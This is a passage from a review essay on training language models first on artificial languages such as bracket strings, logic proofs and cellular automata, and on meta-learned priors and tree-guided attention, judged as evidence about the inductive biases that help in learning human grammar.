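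The evidence for the C-RASP half of the hypothesis is weak. 1-Dyck meets both conditions and k-Dyck only one, yet k-Dyck did better, though 1-Dyck may have been held back by having only two tokens. The copy language meets neither condition, so its poor result doesn't show which one matters. The researchers' program for k-Shuffle Dyck also never leaves more than 16 brackets open, and they matched the depths of the nested strings to it. If depth is limited, k-Dyck does fit into C-RASP, because a program can keep a separate counter for each type of bracket at each depth. That takes 64 × 16 = 1,024 counters instead of 64. A network might well need longer to learn this and then be just as well prepared, which is roughly what happened.

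The work's best-known result is a saving of about 33 per cent in training tokens, from a larger run with Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. One copy of the model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of C4. A second copy trained first on about 0.03 billion tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck, then on C4, and reached the first copy's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the k-Shuffle Dyck. The second copy still needed more than ten times as much English as the highest estimate for a five-year-old.

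### Grammar scores

All four artificial languages raised accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs, by less than one percentage point, while additional English did not raise it. The margins of error are about as large as the gains.

The scores for separate areas of grammar are more informative. With k-Shuffle Dyck, accuracy rose from 51.7 to 58.3 per cent on words like "ever", which need a licensing word such as "only" or "not", and from 87.9 to 92.1 per cent on irregular word forms. It fell from 70.5 to 68.9 per cent on filler-gap dependencies, such as the link between "what" and "bought" in "What did the girl say that she had bought?", where "what" is the object of "bought". A distant pair of brackets is a fairly direct model of such a link, so filler-gap dependencies should be among the areas where brackets help most.

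Hu and colleagues also tested recall with short stories in which someone reads the same list of words twice. A network that can recall the list should predict the second reading easily. k-Shuffle Dyck lowered the loss from 3.393 to 3.297, while k-Dyck lowered it to 3.338. The difference between the two is larger than the margins of error. In these experiments, crossing brackets therefore had their clearest advantage over nested ones in list recall, which is not a grammatical skill.

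### Two tests of mechanism

Each layer of a transformer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Hu and colleagues tested whether the heads a network had learned to match brackets with later helped it predict English. In a network trained on k-Shuffle Dyck, they searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on English and switched off the other half by fixing each head's output at its average. With only the bracket heads left, the network predicted English better than networks with a random half of their heads left. With only the other half left, it predicted English poorly.

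So the network did reuse those heads, but it is less certain whether they handle syntax. With only the bracket heads left, accuracy fell more on word forms than on syntax and meaning, which suggests that the bracket heads specialise in structure. But the bracket phase had also improved the full network's accuracy on word forms, and a head that finds earlier tokens well would be useful for many purposes.

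In the other test, the researchers checked whether the network learns the rule behind the brackets or only their local statistics. They built three imitation corpora that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck but didn't require brackets to close. All three prepared the network less well than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, though the corpus based on triples came closest and the one based on single tokens did worst. Some of the benefit seems to come from short-range patterns, and the rest requires dependencies between distant tokens.

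### What this means for human learners

These results weaken the case that the success of crossing brackets tells us something about language. A transformer can easily keep 64 separate counts. A learner that stored unfinished phrases in a stack would learn k-Dyck easily but have great difficulty with k-Shuffle Dyck, and it might benefit more from nested brackets, even if it then learned the same English.

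Nobody knows whether children are more like the counting learner or the stack learner, and they may be like neither. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with other architectures, such as recurrent networks. The order of the languages would reflect the learners if it changed with the architecture while the English stayed the same, but there would be a better argument that it reflects English if it held across very different learners.

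### Data modelled on syntax and on logic

Brackets lack much of what linguists consider typical of grammar. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tried to supply it. Their title borrows Chomsky's term for the innate endowment that guides a child towards a grammar. They wrote a generator called MP-STRUCT, which takes its operations from the Minimalist Program, Chomsky's later theory of syntax. For a sentence like "The dogs chase a cat", the generator works roughly like this:

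1. Merge: combine words into phrases, and phrases into a clause with a subject, a verb and an object.
2. Agree: mark the subject as plural and copy the mark to the position that carries tense.
3. Move: copy the subject to a place further left and leave a trace, a marker of where it came from. In some clauses, a question phrase moves to the front as well.
4. Write out the brackets, labels, marks and traces, and leave out the words.

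After 500 steps on these strings, Pythia-1B needed 29 per cent less training to match a network without a first phase. Mita and colleagues found the same reduction with k-Shuffle Dyck in their own runs. Leaving out any of the three operations made the final loss worse. Linguists designed the strings to resemble grammar, but training on them didn't improve the model's grammar. Its BLiMP score was 75.5 per cent with MP-STRUCT, 75.8 with no first phase and 76.4 with k-Shuffle Dyck, which consists of plain brackets.

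After training on MP-STRUCT, a network learned English clearly less well when the researchers reversed the order of the tokens, whereas after k-Shuffle Dyck it learned reversed and normal English about equally well. Mita and colleagues point out that moved phrases in MP-STRUCT strings always go to the left, so reversal breaks a pattern the network has already learned. A network could have this directional bias without any bias toward hierarchical rules.

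A simplified version, MP-STRUCT CORE, saved 31 per cent. It adds landmarks, which are tokens that always stand next to a particular kind of link, much as "that" often introduces a clause in English. The researchers argue that landmarks help by narrowing down where a network has to search for the other end of a link. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that landmarks also enlarge the vocabulary and may make the strings more predictable. The savings varied by 5 to 7 percentage points between runs, so the difference between 31 and 29 per cent is not meaningful.

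Mita and colleagues also present CORE as a counterexample to the expressivity hypothesis, because a landmark has to stand directly before its bracket and a C-RASP program, which looks at one position at a time, can't check that. This is true of C-RASP as Yang and Chiang defined it, but the version that Huang and colleagues used to predict learning can refer to neighbouring positions. One of their sample programs only finds an *a* directly followed by a *b*. CORE also builds every clause from one small template and joins the clauses end to end, so a program that checks neighbours may well be able to recognise it. The good results with k-Dyck are still better evidence against the C-RASP condition.

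In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) used formal proofs instead. They collected 247 rules of inference, such as "from P → Q and P, conclude Q", and chained them into derivations. A network received the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and had to produce the next step. After 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, it trained on about 100 billion tokens of English. Other networks trained first on brackets or on simple algorithms such as sorting, or trained only on English.

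| First phase | Perplexity on English | Average on 17 skill tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3 |
| Algorithms | 11.088 | 76.8 |
| Brackets | 11.074 | 80.3 |
| Logic | 11.074 | 87.4 |

On BLiMP, all four networks reached about 80 per cent within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stopped improving, with the brackets network marginally ahead. Logic produced its large gain on the skill tasks, such as manipulating strings, forming words and answering questions about a text. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once and kept only tasks on which at least one network with a first phase had reached 80 per cent. Still, logic's lead of seven points over brackets is hard to dismiss. The lead is in general skill with text, since the networks' knowledge of grammar was practically the same.

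### Induction circuits

The most detailed account of what networks keep from a first phase of training concerns copying. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on English, German, Turkish, k-Shuffle Dyck or sequences of word classes (noun, verb and so on). They then discarded everything tied to the old vocabulary and trained the networks on new English text. After 10 million words of this text, perplexity was up to 45 per cent lower in networks that had started with English than in networks with no first phase. The reduction was 37 per cent for Turkish, 35 for German, 20 for word classes and 11 for k-Shuffle Dyck. Turkish therefore gave most of the benefit of English, despite having a very different grammar.

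Fittschen and colleagues traced the benefit to an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. In the text "a b c a b", for example, one head marks c as preceded by b. When the network reaches the second b, a head in a later layer attends to the position marked "preceded by b", which holds c, and predicts that c comes next. The circuit only needs to match identical tokens, so it works for any vocabulary.

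Three interventions support this account, all measured after 30 million words of new English:

- The researchers copied the circuit, together with the network's first layer, into a network with random weights. This gave it 79 per cent of the full benefit. Copying the first layer with six random heads gave 37 per cent.
- They replaced the same parts of the original network with random weights, and only 6 per cent of the benefit remained.
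- They wrote a circuit by hand into a random network, using a few measurements of the original but none of its weights. Perplexity was 70.5, against 70.9 for the original network and 88.4 with no first phase.

The hand-built circuit gave the network the whole head start, even though it contains no knowledge of any language. The advantage is short-lived, because a network without a first phase develops its own induction circuit after roughly 15 to 30 million words. By 300 million words, starting with English lowered perplexity by only about 1 per cent.

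This may explain why the copy language failed in Hu and colleagues' experiment, even though it trains networks to continue repeated sequences. They measured the loss after several hundred million words of English, by which time any network would have learned to copy. The copy language did improve recall of repeated lists, from 3.393 to 3.341, so the network had retained something from it, but nobody has checked whether that was an induction circuit.

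k-Shuffle Dyck works differently. It produced no induction circuit in Fittschen and colleagues' networks, and its benefit peaked after only 4 to 5 million words, before any of the networks could copy. A small part then lasted. At 300 million words, the best network that had started with brackets was still 3 per cent ahead of those with no first phase, and also ahead of those that had started with English. That late result rests on one size of bracket corpus, with three runs. Fittschen and colleagues did not look for the mechanism behind it. If brackets do give a transformer a lasting bias towards linguistic structure, this remainder is where to look for it, but it could equally be another general skill that English takes longer to teach.

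## Do the gains from artificial languages hold up?

Hu and colleagues measured their 33 per cent saving in training tokens in a single run of their larger network. Runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can end with different losses, so one run can't show how much of the saving is due to chance.

### The same experiment with different seeds

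For *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, a team at Charles University in Prague repeated the experiment in English, Dutch, Danish, Czech, Albanian and Finnish. They used three sizes of network and two tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens), and ran each setup with three random seeds. They trained networks for 500 steps on nested or crossing brackets, with 64 or 128 types of bracket, and then on about 655 million tokens of text. They measured what share of the training tokens these networks saved in reaching the final loss of a network trained only on text, including the bracket tokens in the total. If a bracket-trained network never reached that loss, they calculated the text-only network's saving instead and reported it as a negative number.

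The largest networks, with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 3, gave these savings on English:

| Seed | Nested, 64 types | Nested, 128 types | Crossing, 64 types | Crossing, 128 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +16% | +18% | +17% | +16% |
| Run 2 | −17% | −19% | −22% | −22% |
| Run 3 | −22% | +21% | −21% | −19% |

In run 1 all four bracket languages helped by about the same amount, and in run 2 all four did harm. The simplest explanation is that the baseline, a network trained without a first phase, did badly in run 1 and well in run 2. Much of the apparent effect of brackets would then be chance variation in the baseline. The measure also magnifies small differences, because loss falls so slowly towards the end of training that a tiny gap in final loss can correspond to a fifth of the tokens.

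The smallest networks gave more consistent results across runs. Of their 48 combinations of language, tokenizer and brackets, 20 gained in all three runs, 6 lost in all three and 22 were mixed. Fifteen of the 20 consistent gains used Meta's Llama 3 tokenizer. The researchers wrote brackets as numbers, and the Gemma tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so the bracket "209" becomes three tokens instead of one. The network then has to match groups of digits, so it is in effect learning a different artificial language.

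The smallest network, with the Llama tokenizer and nested brackets of 128 types, gained in all 18 of its runs, three in each language. It saved between 1 and 31 per cent of the tokens, about 20 per cent on average. The researchers singled out this set-up from 24 after seeing the results, but 18 gains out of 18 are unlikely to be luck. With crossing brackets of 128 types, the same network lost in 8 of 18 runs. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found the opposite ranking, with crossing brackets ahead of nested ones.

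### Do languages with more crossing links gain more?

If crossing brackets help because human languages contain crossing links, languages with more of those links should gain more. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* tested this on the smallest networks by measuring the share of crossing links in samples of each language and comparing it with the gain from crossing brackets. It reports no significant positive correlation, either on average or consistently across runs.

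This result bears more directly on the claim about cognition than any other result on pre-pretraining. When researchers vary only the artificial language, any gain could come from a general skill, such as finding earlier tokens, that helps with any text. Here they varied the human language. A general skill might help all six languages about equally, but a bias suited to crossing links should help most in languages where such links are common.

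The test is still weak. With only six languages, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, even before correcting for testing many properties at once. Variation between seeds makes a real relation harder to detect, and all six languages are European. The result doesn't refute the claim, but the claim still lacks the evidence that would best support it.

### Two questions that need different designs

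Engineers want to know whether computing time is better spent training on brackets or on more text, while researchers who study language acquisition want to know whether a certain bias helps a learner when the limited input stays the same.

The engineer needs a compute-matched design, in which every network gets the same total amount of computation, so a first phase leaves less for text. The question about acquisition calls for an additive design, in which every network gets the same text and the first phase is extra. Children don't hear fewer sentences because they were born with a predisposition, so the first phase shouldn't reduce the amount of text a network gets.

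Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, used both designs. Their artificial data included crossing brackets of 128 types and the output of neural cellular automata. An automaton of this kind is a grid of coloured cells in which a small random network computes each cell's next colour from its neighbours. The language model reads the successive grids as one long sequence, which has patterns that repeat over time but no brackets or nesting. The researchers ran three seeds, and in most experiments they tuned training settings such as the learning rate separately for each kind of data.

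In the compute-matched experiments, artificial data never beat text. One experiment allowed only 100 million tokens of text, so a network trained only on text was trained on the same tokens several times. Spending 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the computation on artificial data still made the final loss worse. When text was unlimited, the differences were small, but brackets still didn't help. A network with 881 million weights did equally well with and without them after 50 billion tokens.

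### Starting weights

Part of the reported benefit may come from poor starting weights in the networks used for comparison. Dan Lee and colleagues trained a network on automata before training it on about 9 billion tokens of web text, and reported 8.6 per cent lower perplexity. Stern and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a 5.4 per cent reduction.

Stern and colleagues then reduced the standard deviation of the random initial embeddings from 1, the value Lee and colleagues had used, to 0.02. This change alone lowered the perplexity of the network without a first phase by 9.0 per cent, and the difference between the two networks almost disappeared.

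A first phase of training may therefore help partly by moving badly scaled weights into a better range. That would help an engineer who had chosen the wrong scale, but it isn't a bias towards any linguistic structure. Starting both networks from the same weights doesn't rule out this explanation, because one network gets an extra phase in which to correct them.

### The result at child scale

In the additive experiments, networks with 336 million weights were trained on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of web text. At 50 and 100 million tokens, networks first trained on brackets or automata reached a lower loss than any network without a first phase, regardless of the latter's starting weights. At 1 billion tokens, this advantage disappeared when all networks had the kind of starting weights that worked best for that amount of text, but it remained with the other two kinds.

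This result is the most relevant to acquisition because 50 to 100 million tokens is roughly as much language as a child receives. A network with a suitable first phase of training learns more from the same limited text. The gain disappears at 1 billion tokens, which is expected because a bias should matter most when data are scarce.

It is much less clear that the networks learned more grammar. These are the BLiMP scores for the starting weights that worked best at 1 billion tokens, in per cent of minimal pairs correct:

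| Tokens of text | No first phase | Crossing brackets | Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 69.1 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| 100 million | 71.9 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| 1 billion | 77.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |

The standard deviations between seeds range from 0.1 to 0.8 points, so none of these differences means much, and the other starting weights gave no clear gain either. The compute-matched experiment with 100 million tokens showed one possible sign of better grammar. Networks trained with 10 per cent of their computation on artificial data scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on BLiMP than those trained only on text, despite their worse loss. However, they also had 21 or 22 layers instead of 20, because Stern and colleagues searched for the best size separately for each condition. The extra layers could explain the difference.

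Training on data from automata lowered the loss at child scale just as training on brackets did, so the networks didn't need brackets or phrases to get these gains. The best amount of artificial data was also sometimes very large. It was 1 billion tokens of brackets for 100 million tokens of text, but only 20 million for 50 million tokens of text.

Kumar, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models with LoRA and Artificial Languages*, used even less text, a corpus of 10 million words that includes speech to children. They trained a transformer to fill in masked tokens in bracket strings, then froze it and trained only small added matrices on the text. The transformer's word embeddings came from a simpler model already trained on the same corpus. The model scored 58.2 per cent on BLiMP when first trained on crossing brackets and 56.0 per cent when first trained on nested brackets,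 which agrees with Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's results.

This is weak support, because the researchers didn't test the same embeddings without brackets. With random embeddings, crossing brackets didn't improve the score, which was 52.7 per cent with them and 53.1 without. Ordinary training of the whole network on the text gave 56.3 per cent, barely more than the 54.9 of a network with random weights. None of these networks had learned much grammar, so their ranking is weak evidence about which bias helps a learner acquire it.

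### Forgetting after the switch to text

An injected bias can only guide learning if it survives the start of training on text. Stern and colleagues tracked how well their networks still predicted the artificial data after switching to text. They used a single vocabulary for both phases in this test, although they normally replaced the embeddings between phases. Loss on brackets, automata and program code began to rise as soon as the networks started training on text.

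The researchers then spread the artificial data throughout training, so that it made up 5 per cent of every batch. The networks kept improving on that data, but they didn't become significantly better at predicting text in general. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for these runs at that scale, so a better schedule might still help.

But forgetting how to predict brackets is different from losing a bias. When bracket tokens no longer appear in training, a network learns to give them almost no probability. Stern and colleagues reply that performance on code also declined, even though most tokens in code also occur in ordinary text. This suggests that the network overwrites part of what it learned, but it could lose the conventions of a programming language and still keep a general tendency to link distant tokens. Hu and colleagues had found that networks reuse their bracket-matching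 heads for English, which suggests that some of what they learned from brackets survives.

### Larger networks and the case for retrieval

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained networks of three sizes, from 500 million to 7 billion weights, on four mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Training runs used 21 to 100 billion tokens. Training first on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and mixture, usually by 1 to 2 points. The gain remained after 100 billion tokens. When the researchers repeated one combination with three seeds, the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

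BLiMP scores were far less stable. In that combination, the effect of brackets was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. In half of the 12 combinations, the effect at the end of training had the opposite sign from the average effect over the second half of training. One network trained first on brackets dropped from 79.5 to 64.4 per cent on BLiMP between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while its average on the other tests rose. It is very unlikely to have unlearned that much English grammar, so a single BLiMP score at the end of training is unreliable for measuring small differences.

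The lasting gains on other tests conflict with the results of Stern and colleagues, whose 881-million-weight networks scored the same on 22 tests with and without brackets. Several differences could explain this. Yamaguchi and colleagues used both smaller and larger networks, but kept the same rule for starting weights for all of them and didn't tune the training settings separately for networks with and without a first phase. Some of their gain might therefore disappear with a better baseline. But a control group given 500 extra steps of ordinary text gained almost nothing, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

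Yamaguchi and colleagues think the first phase teaches networks to retrieve information from earlier in a text. In networks with 3 billion weights, automata raised the average score by 1.2 points, and crossing brackets raised it by 1.3. Mita and colleagues' MP-STRUCT CORE, which linguists designed to resemble grammar, raised it by 0.9. A task called Set, in which the network removes duplicates from a list, lowered it by 7.2 points. The three helpful kinds of data require a network to find a particular earlier position, whereas Set only requires it to track which tokens have already occurred.

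Four tasks are a small basis for this explanation, and they differ in other ways too. The researchers also found that training on crossing brackets lowered the loss in all 12 combinations on stories that repeat a list of words. But they averaged the loss over the whole story, so a network that was better at predicting English in general would also score better. Retrieval still fits the evidence better than grammar, since automata have no grammatical structure to transfer.

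Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025) reached a similar view using very small networks in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*. They trained a network of 8 million weights on brackets, then froze everything but the embeddings and trained those on simple English stories. The loss was 2.8 after nested brackets and 2.7 after crossing ones. It fell to 2.4 when they also limited each block of 16 crossing-bracket tokens to eight types of bracket, with each token occurring once, so that the network could predict the later tokens by elimination.

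After the bracket phase, the network's embeddings formed two clusters, one for opening brackets and one for closing ones. Budnikov and Yamshchikov found no such division among the English words after the second phase. They compare the result to reservoir computing, a technique in which a fixed network performs many arbitrary computations and training only selects the useful ones. On this view, an artificial language helps by making the network's computations more varied, whether or not the language resembles a human one. On ten questions about subject–verb agreement, the order was reversed, and nested brackets did best. Ten questions are too few to establish this, but the result suggests that the best preparation for predicting text may not be the best for learning grammar.

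### What a convincing experiment would need

To show that training on brackets gives a learner a useful bias towards human grammar, researchers would need to run both phases several times, with new random weights for the first phase each time. BLiMP scores often vary by about half a point between seeds, so an experiment needs about 17 runs of each kind, rather than three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point gain. Researchers would also need to give the networks without a first phase the starting weights and learning rates that suit them best. Otherwise, what looks like a useful bias may only be the first phase compensating for poor starting weights or learning rates.

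The text should contain at most 100 million words and resemble what children hear, unlike web pages. The first phase should be in addition to this text. Other networks should start with automata or another task that requires retrieval but has no phrases, because any advantage that brackets share with those tasks isn't evidence for a grammatical bias. Repeating the experiment in many languages that differ widely in their share of crossing links would fairly test the prediction about those links.

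Most importantly, researchers should train the networks on text that fits a hierarchical and a linear rule equally well, then test them on sentences for which the two rules predict different results. Researchers have begun to test bracket training on rare constructions, where a bias would matter most.

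## Other ways to build in a bias: learned priors, tree-guided attention and limited memory

Pre-pretraining gives researchers only indirect control over a bias, because they choose the artificial language but not what the network learns from it. To build in a chosen bias more directly, researchers can search for initial weights that make a network learn in a certain way, use sentence structure to guide its attention, or limit how far back in the text it can attend.

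### Finding starting weights by meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it learns new ones faster. McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, applied it to invented languages. They used a version called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which has an inner and an outer loop:

1. Draw a language at random from a defined space of languages, and draw a training set and a test set from it.
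2. In the inner loop, copy the network and train the copy on the training set in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the copy's loss on the test set.
4. In the outer loop, discard the copy and adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, trained in the same way, would do better on that test.
5. Draw another language and start again, thousands of times over.

The outer loop changes the original weights θ by −γ∇L(θ′), where θ′ is the copy's weights after the inner loop, L is the loss on the test set, γ is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Because θ′ depends on θ, the gradient runs back through all the training in the inner loop. The outer loop therefore favours weights that are easy to train, even if the untrained network predicts no language well.

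Pre-pretraining has no such loop. Suppose half of the sampled languages put the verb before the object and half put it after. A network trained on the mixture learns to give each order a probability of one half. Meta-learning instead searches for initial weights from which a few sentences are enough to make the network strongly favour the order they use.

McCoy and colleagues tried this on syllables. They took their space of languages from Optimality Theory, in which all languages share the same constraints but rank them differently, and the higher-ranked constraint applies when two conflict. The four constraints were that every syllable starts with a consonant, no syllable ends with one, no sound is inserted and no sound is deleted. If the constraints against inserting and deleting sounds rank highest, the input "kep" stays unchanged. If the constraint against final consonants ranks highest,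 "kep" becomes "ke.pa" when deletion is ranked as worse than insertion, and "ke" when insertion is ranked as worse. The 24 possible rankings produce only eight different patterns, but the languages also differed in their consonants and vowels.

After meta-training on 20,000 of these languages, the network received 100 examples from each of 1,000 new ones. It then got 98.8 per cent of new words exactly right, compared with 6.5 per cent for the same network with random starting weights.

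Fast learning alone doesn't show which bias produced it, so McCoy and colleagues also built languages that broke the intended pattern. They compared how many examples the network needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on these languages and on languages that followed the pattern.

| What the deviant languages lacked | Extra examples needed, random weights | Extra examples needed, meta-learned weights |
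|---|---|---|
| The two intended constraints on syllables | 1.2 times as many | 5.6 times as many |
| A consistent ranking of the constraints | 3.6 times | 97.1 times |
| A consistent set of constraints | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |

The network could still learn the deviant languages, so these are soft preferences. In a further test, the researchers withheld a whole class of examples. If a language adds a consonant to the front of a vowel–consonant word, it should do the same to a single-vowel word. The meta-trained network mostly made this generalization from the first kind of word alone, while the network with random weights mostly failed.

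One of the biases was narrower than intended. The network acquired a preference for extending a pattern to longer words, but only up to five sounds, the maximum length in meta-training. After training on shorter words, it scored only 59 per cent on words of six sounds.

### A prior over formal languages

In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths aimed for a more general bias. A Bayesian learner gives every hypothesis a prior probability before it sees any data, then multiplies this by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. If the prior favours short descriptions, a learner that sees the strings a, aa and aaa can conclude that any number of a's is allowed, because "one or more a's" is a shorter description than a list of three strings. Bayesian learners can learn from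 very few examples, but searching through the possible hypotheses takes too long to run them on a corpus of real speech.

McCoy and Griffiths wanted a network with the same preferences. They defined formal languages by combining a few primitives, such as "either this or that" and "one or more copies of". In one such language, each string is an A, one or more C's, and then an F or a B. The primitives also allowed nesting, as in AABB, and synchrony, in which distant parts of a string must match. Languages that needed fewer primitives had a higher probability. They meta-trained the network on 25,000 languages drawn from this distribution.

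McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 formal languages that Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi had used for a Bayesian learner in 2022. The network needed about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, while an ordinary network of the same design needed roughly ten times as many. The Bayesian learner took between a minute and seven days for each language, and the network took five minutes at most. A network trained on the 25,000 languages pooled together, without the two loops, did much worse.

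These networks, like those in the syllable experiments, are LSTMs. McCoy and Griffiths also tried transformers, but the method worked less well on them, probably because LSTMs handle some of the primitives better. The best-known transformer counterpart is Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2023 work. Their network received a few instructions in a tiny invented language, along with the correct responses, and then had to respond to a new instruction. Its weights stayed fixed within each episode, so it had to learn the language by attending to the examples in its input. It therefore models how people combine known words in new ways, rather than how a child learns from millions of words.

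### How much it helps with English

The network was fast enough for McCoy and Griffiths to train it on 8.6 million words of English that parents had said to their children. Its perplexity was 19.66, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary LSTM. The difference held up over 40 runs of each, but it is less than 0.5%. On four collections of minimal pairs, its accuracy was roughly 0.35 to 1.35 percentage points higher.

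Much of the gain on two of these collections came from items testing recursion, one of the primitives. These included sentences like "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", and the meta-trained network usually handled the stacked phrases better. Without the recursion items, its lead disappeared on the plausible sentences (73.1 per cent against 73.3) and shrank to half a percentage point on the implausible ones.

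In *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers says that the simulations don't support this finding. Bowers agrees that it would matter if it were correct, because it would show that language models can learn English rapidly once they have something like a Universal Grammar. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell summarize the objection by saying that the prior doesn't make the models much more data-efficient.

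This is right for the full corpus. The best answer is in the original article, where McCoy and Griffiths argue that a bias should matter little when the training text is large and the test text is of the same kind. They therefore repeated the experiment with less text, down to a sixty-fourth of the corpus. There, the meta-learned weights often helped substantially and never did much harm. But they helped most in small networks with little text and in large networks with a lot of it. If the prior only stood in for missing data, large networks with little text should have benefited too. So the claim of rapid learning is well supported for formal languages, but for English it depends on network size in a way nobody predicted.

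### A prior or a counter?

Other critics doubt that the network acquired a prior at all. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) point out that a Bayesian prior is part of what the learner optimises, so it favours simple hypotheses throughout learning, whereas meta-learning only sets where training starts.

A good starting point for training is still an inductive bias. More data can overrule it, as with a Bayesian prior, but it also weakens with more training on the same data. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on 10 or 100 strings after 6 to 15 passes. Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, and the networks got worse at predicting new strings, most visibly in languages where few of the test strings had occurred in training.

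They also tested longer strings. In the language aⁿbⁿ, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network trained on 1,000 strings, with n no higher than 16, got a perfect score on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. It predicted the end of the string correctly up to n = 38, but ended longer strings too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised that limit to n = 45. The Bayesian learner finds the rule itself and is right for every n.

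Going from 16 to 38 is real generalisation, and children don't need to match 40 items of any kind to learn English. Overfitting seems to me the more serious of the two problems for a model of acquisition, because someone has to decide when to stop training the learner.

 The stopping point is part of the bias, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it by hand.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested whether the simplicity of the sampled languages matters. They wrote 5,000 grammars of varying length and meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the short ones and others mostly on the long ones. If meta-learning passes on a preference for simplicity, the second group should have generalised worse, but the two groups did equally well.

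Goodale and colleagues then meta-trained LSTMs on a single language, giving its symbols new identities in every episode. This barely helped when the language was regular, but with a language such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ it helped as much as meta-training on the 5,000 grammars had. They conclude that the network learns a mechanism, in this case a counter, and reuses it in later training. To check this, they repeated the experiment with GRUs, a related kind of network that can't count in the same way, and the benefit disappeared.

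They didn't look for the counter inside the network. Even their long grammars are short compared with a list of arbitrary strings, so both groups may have had some preference for simplicity. Still, one language worked as well as 5,000, which is hard to explain if the prior was copied from a distribution. The result also resembles what Fittschen and colleagues found in transformers, where a hand-built copying circuit accounted for the whole head start.

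The theory doesn't settle the dispute. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learned models can carry out Bayesian inference, even where exact calculation is infeasible. But Goodale and colleagues point out that the theorem linking MAML to Bayesian learning guarantees only that the starting weights encode some prior, which may not be the one the researchers drew their languages from.

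### Attention along a parse tree

A more direct approach is to show the network which words in a sentence are grammatically linked. *Tree-Planted Transformers* (Yoshida, Someya and Oseki, 2024) did this by training one of a transformer's attention heads to follow a parse tree, a diagram of those links.

To predict "is" in "The author next to the senators is good", the network should attend to the subject, "author", and not to "senators", which is nearer. In a dependency tree, each word has a link to the word it depends on. "Author" is one link away from "is", and "senators" is four links away, by way of "to", "next" and "author". Yoshida and colleagues set the target attention for each earlier word in proportion to e^(−d), where d is the number of links between that word and the word being predicted. The last row of the table shows the result when d is the distance in words instead.

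| | The | author | next | to | the | senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links from "is" | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Target attention by links | 19% | 52% | 19% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| Target attention by word distance | under 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% | 63% |

During training, the network minimises its usual loss plus half of a second loss, which measures how far the chosen head's attention is from the target. The other 143 heads have no attention target. After training, the network runs without trees, like any other transformer.

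Yoshida and colleagues trained two networks the size of GPT-2-small for each kind of guidance, each on 1.8 million sentences of newspaper text. They tested the networks on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests that compare the probabilities a network gives to particular words in closely matched sentences.

| Guidance for the attention head | SyntaxGym score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7 |
| Random distances | 69.0 |
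| Distance in words | 70.1 |
| Phrase-structure trees | 75.8 |
| Dependency trees | 77.1 |

Random distances didn't help, so the gain doesn't come just from adding a second loss. Perplexity was almost the same with dependency trees (47.7) as with no guidance (47.5). Brackets had the opposite effect in most of the pre-pretraining experiments, improving text prediction but leaving grammar scores almost unchanged.

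Scores fell when the second loss was given more weight, and guiding several heads worked less well than guiding one. Dependency trees also lowered the score on garden-path sentences, which briefly mislead human readers. Those tests check whether a network assigns low probability to the words that surprise people, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the trees may have made the network too good at avoiding the wrong reading.

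Transformer Grammars, which Laurent Sartran and colleagues introduced in 2022, build syntax in more deeply. The network generates the tree along with the words, opening and closing phrases as it goes. Once a phrase closes, the network compresses it into a single unit, and later words can attend to that unit but not to the words inside it. Trained on the same newspaper text, a Transformer Grammar scored 82.5 per cent on SyntaxGym, higher than GPT-2, which was trained on far more text. The drawback is that the network assigns probabilities to sentences paired with trees, so to find the probability of a sentence alone, researchers have to add up the probabilities for many possible trees, 300 in this case.

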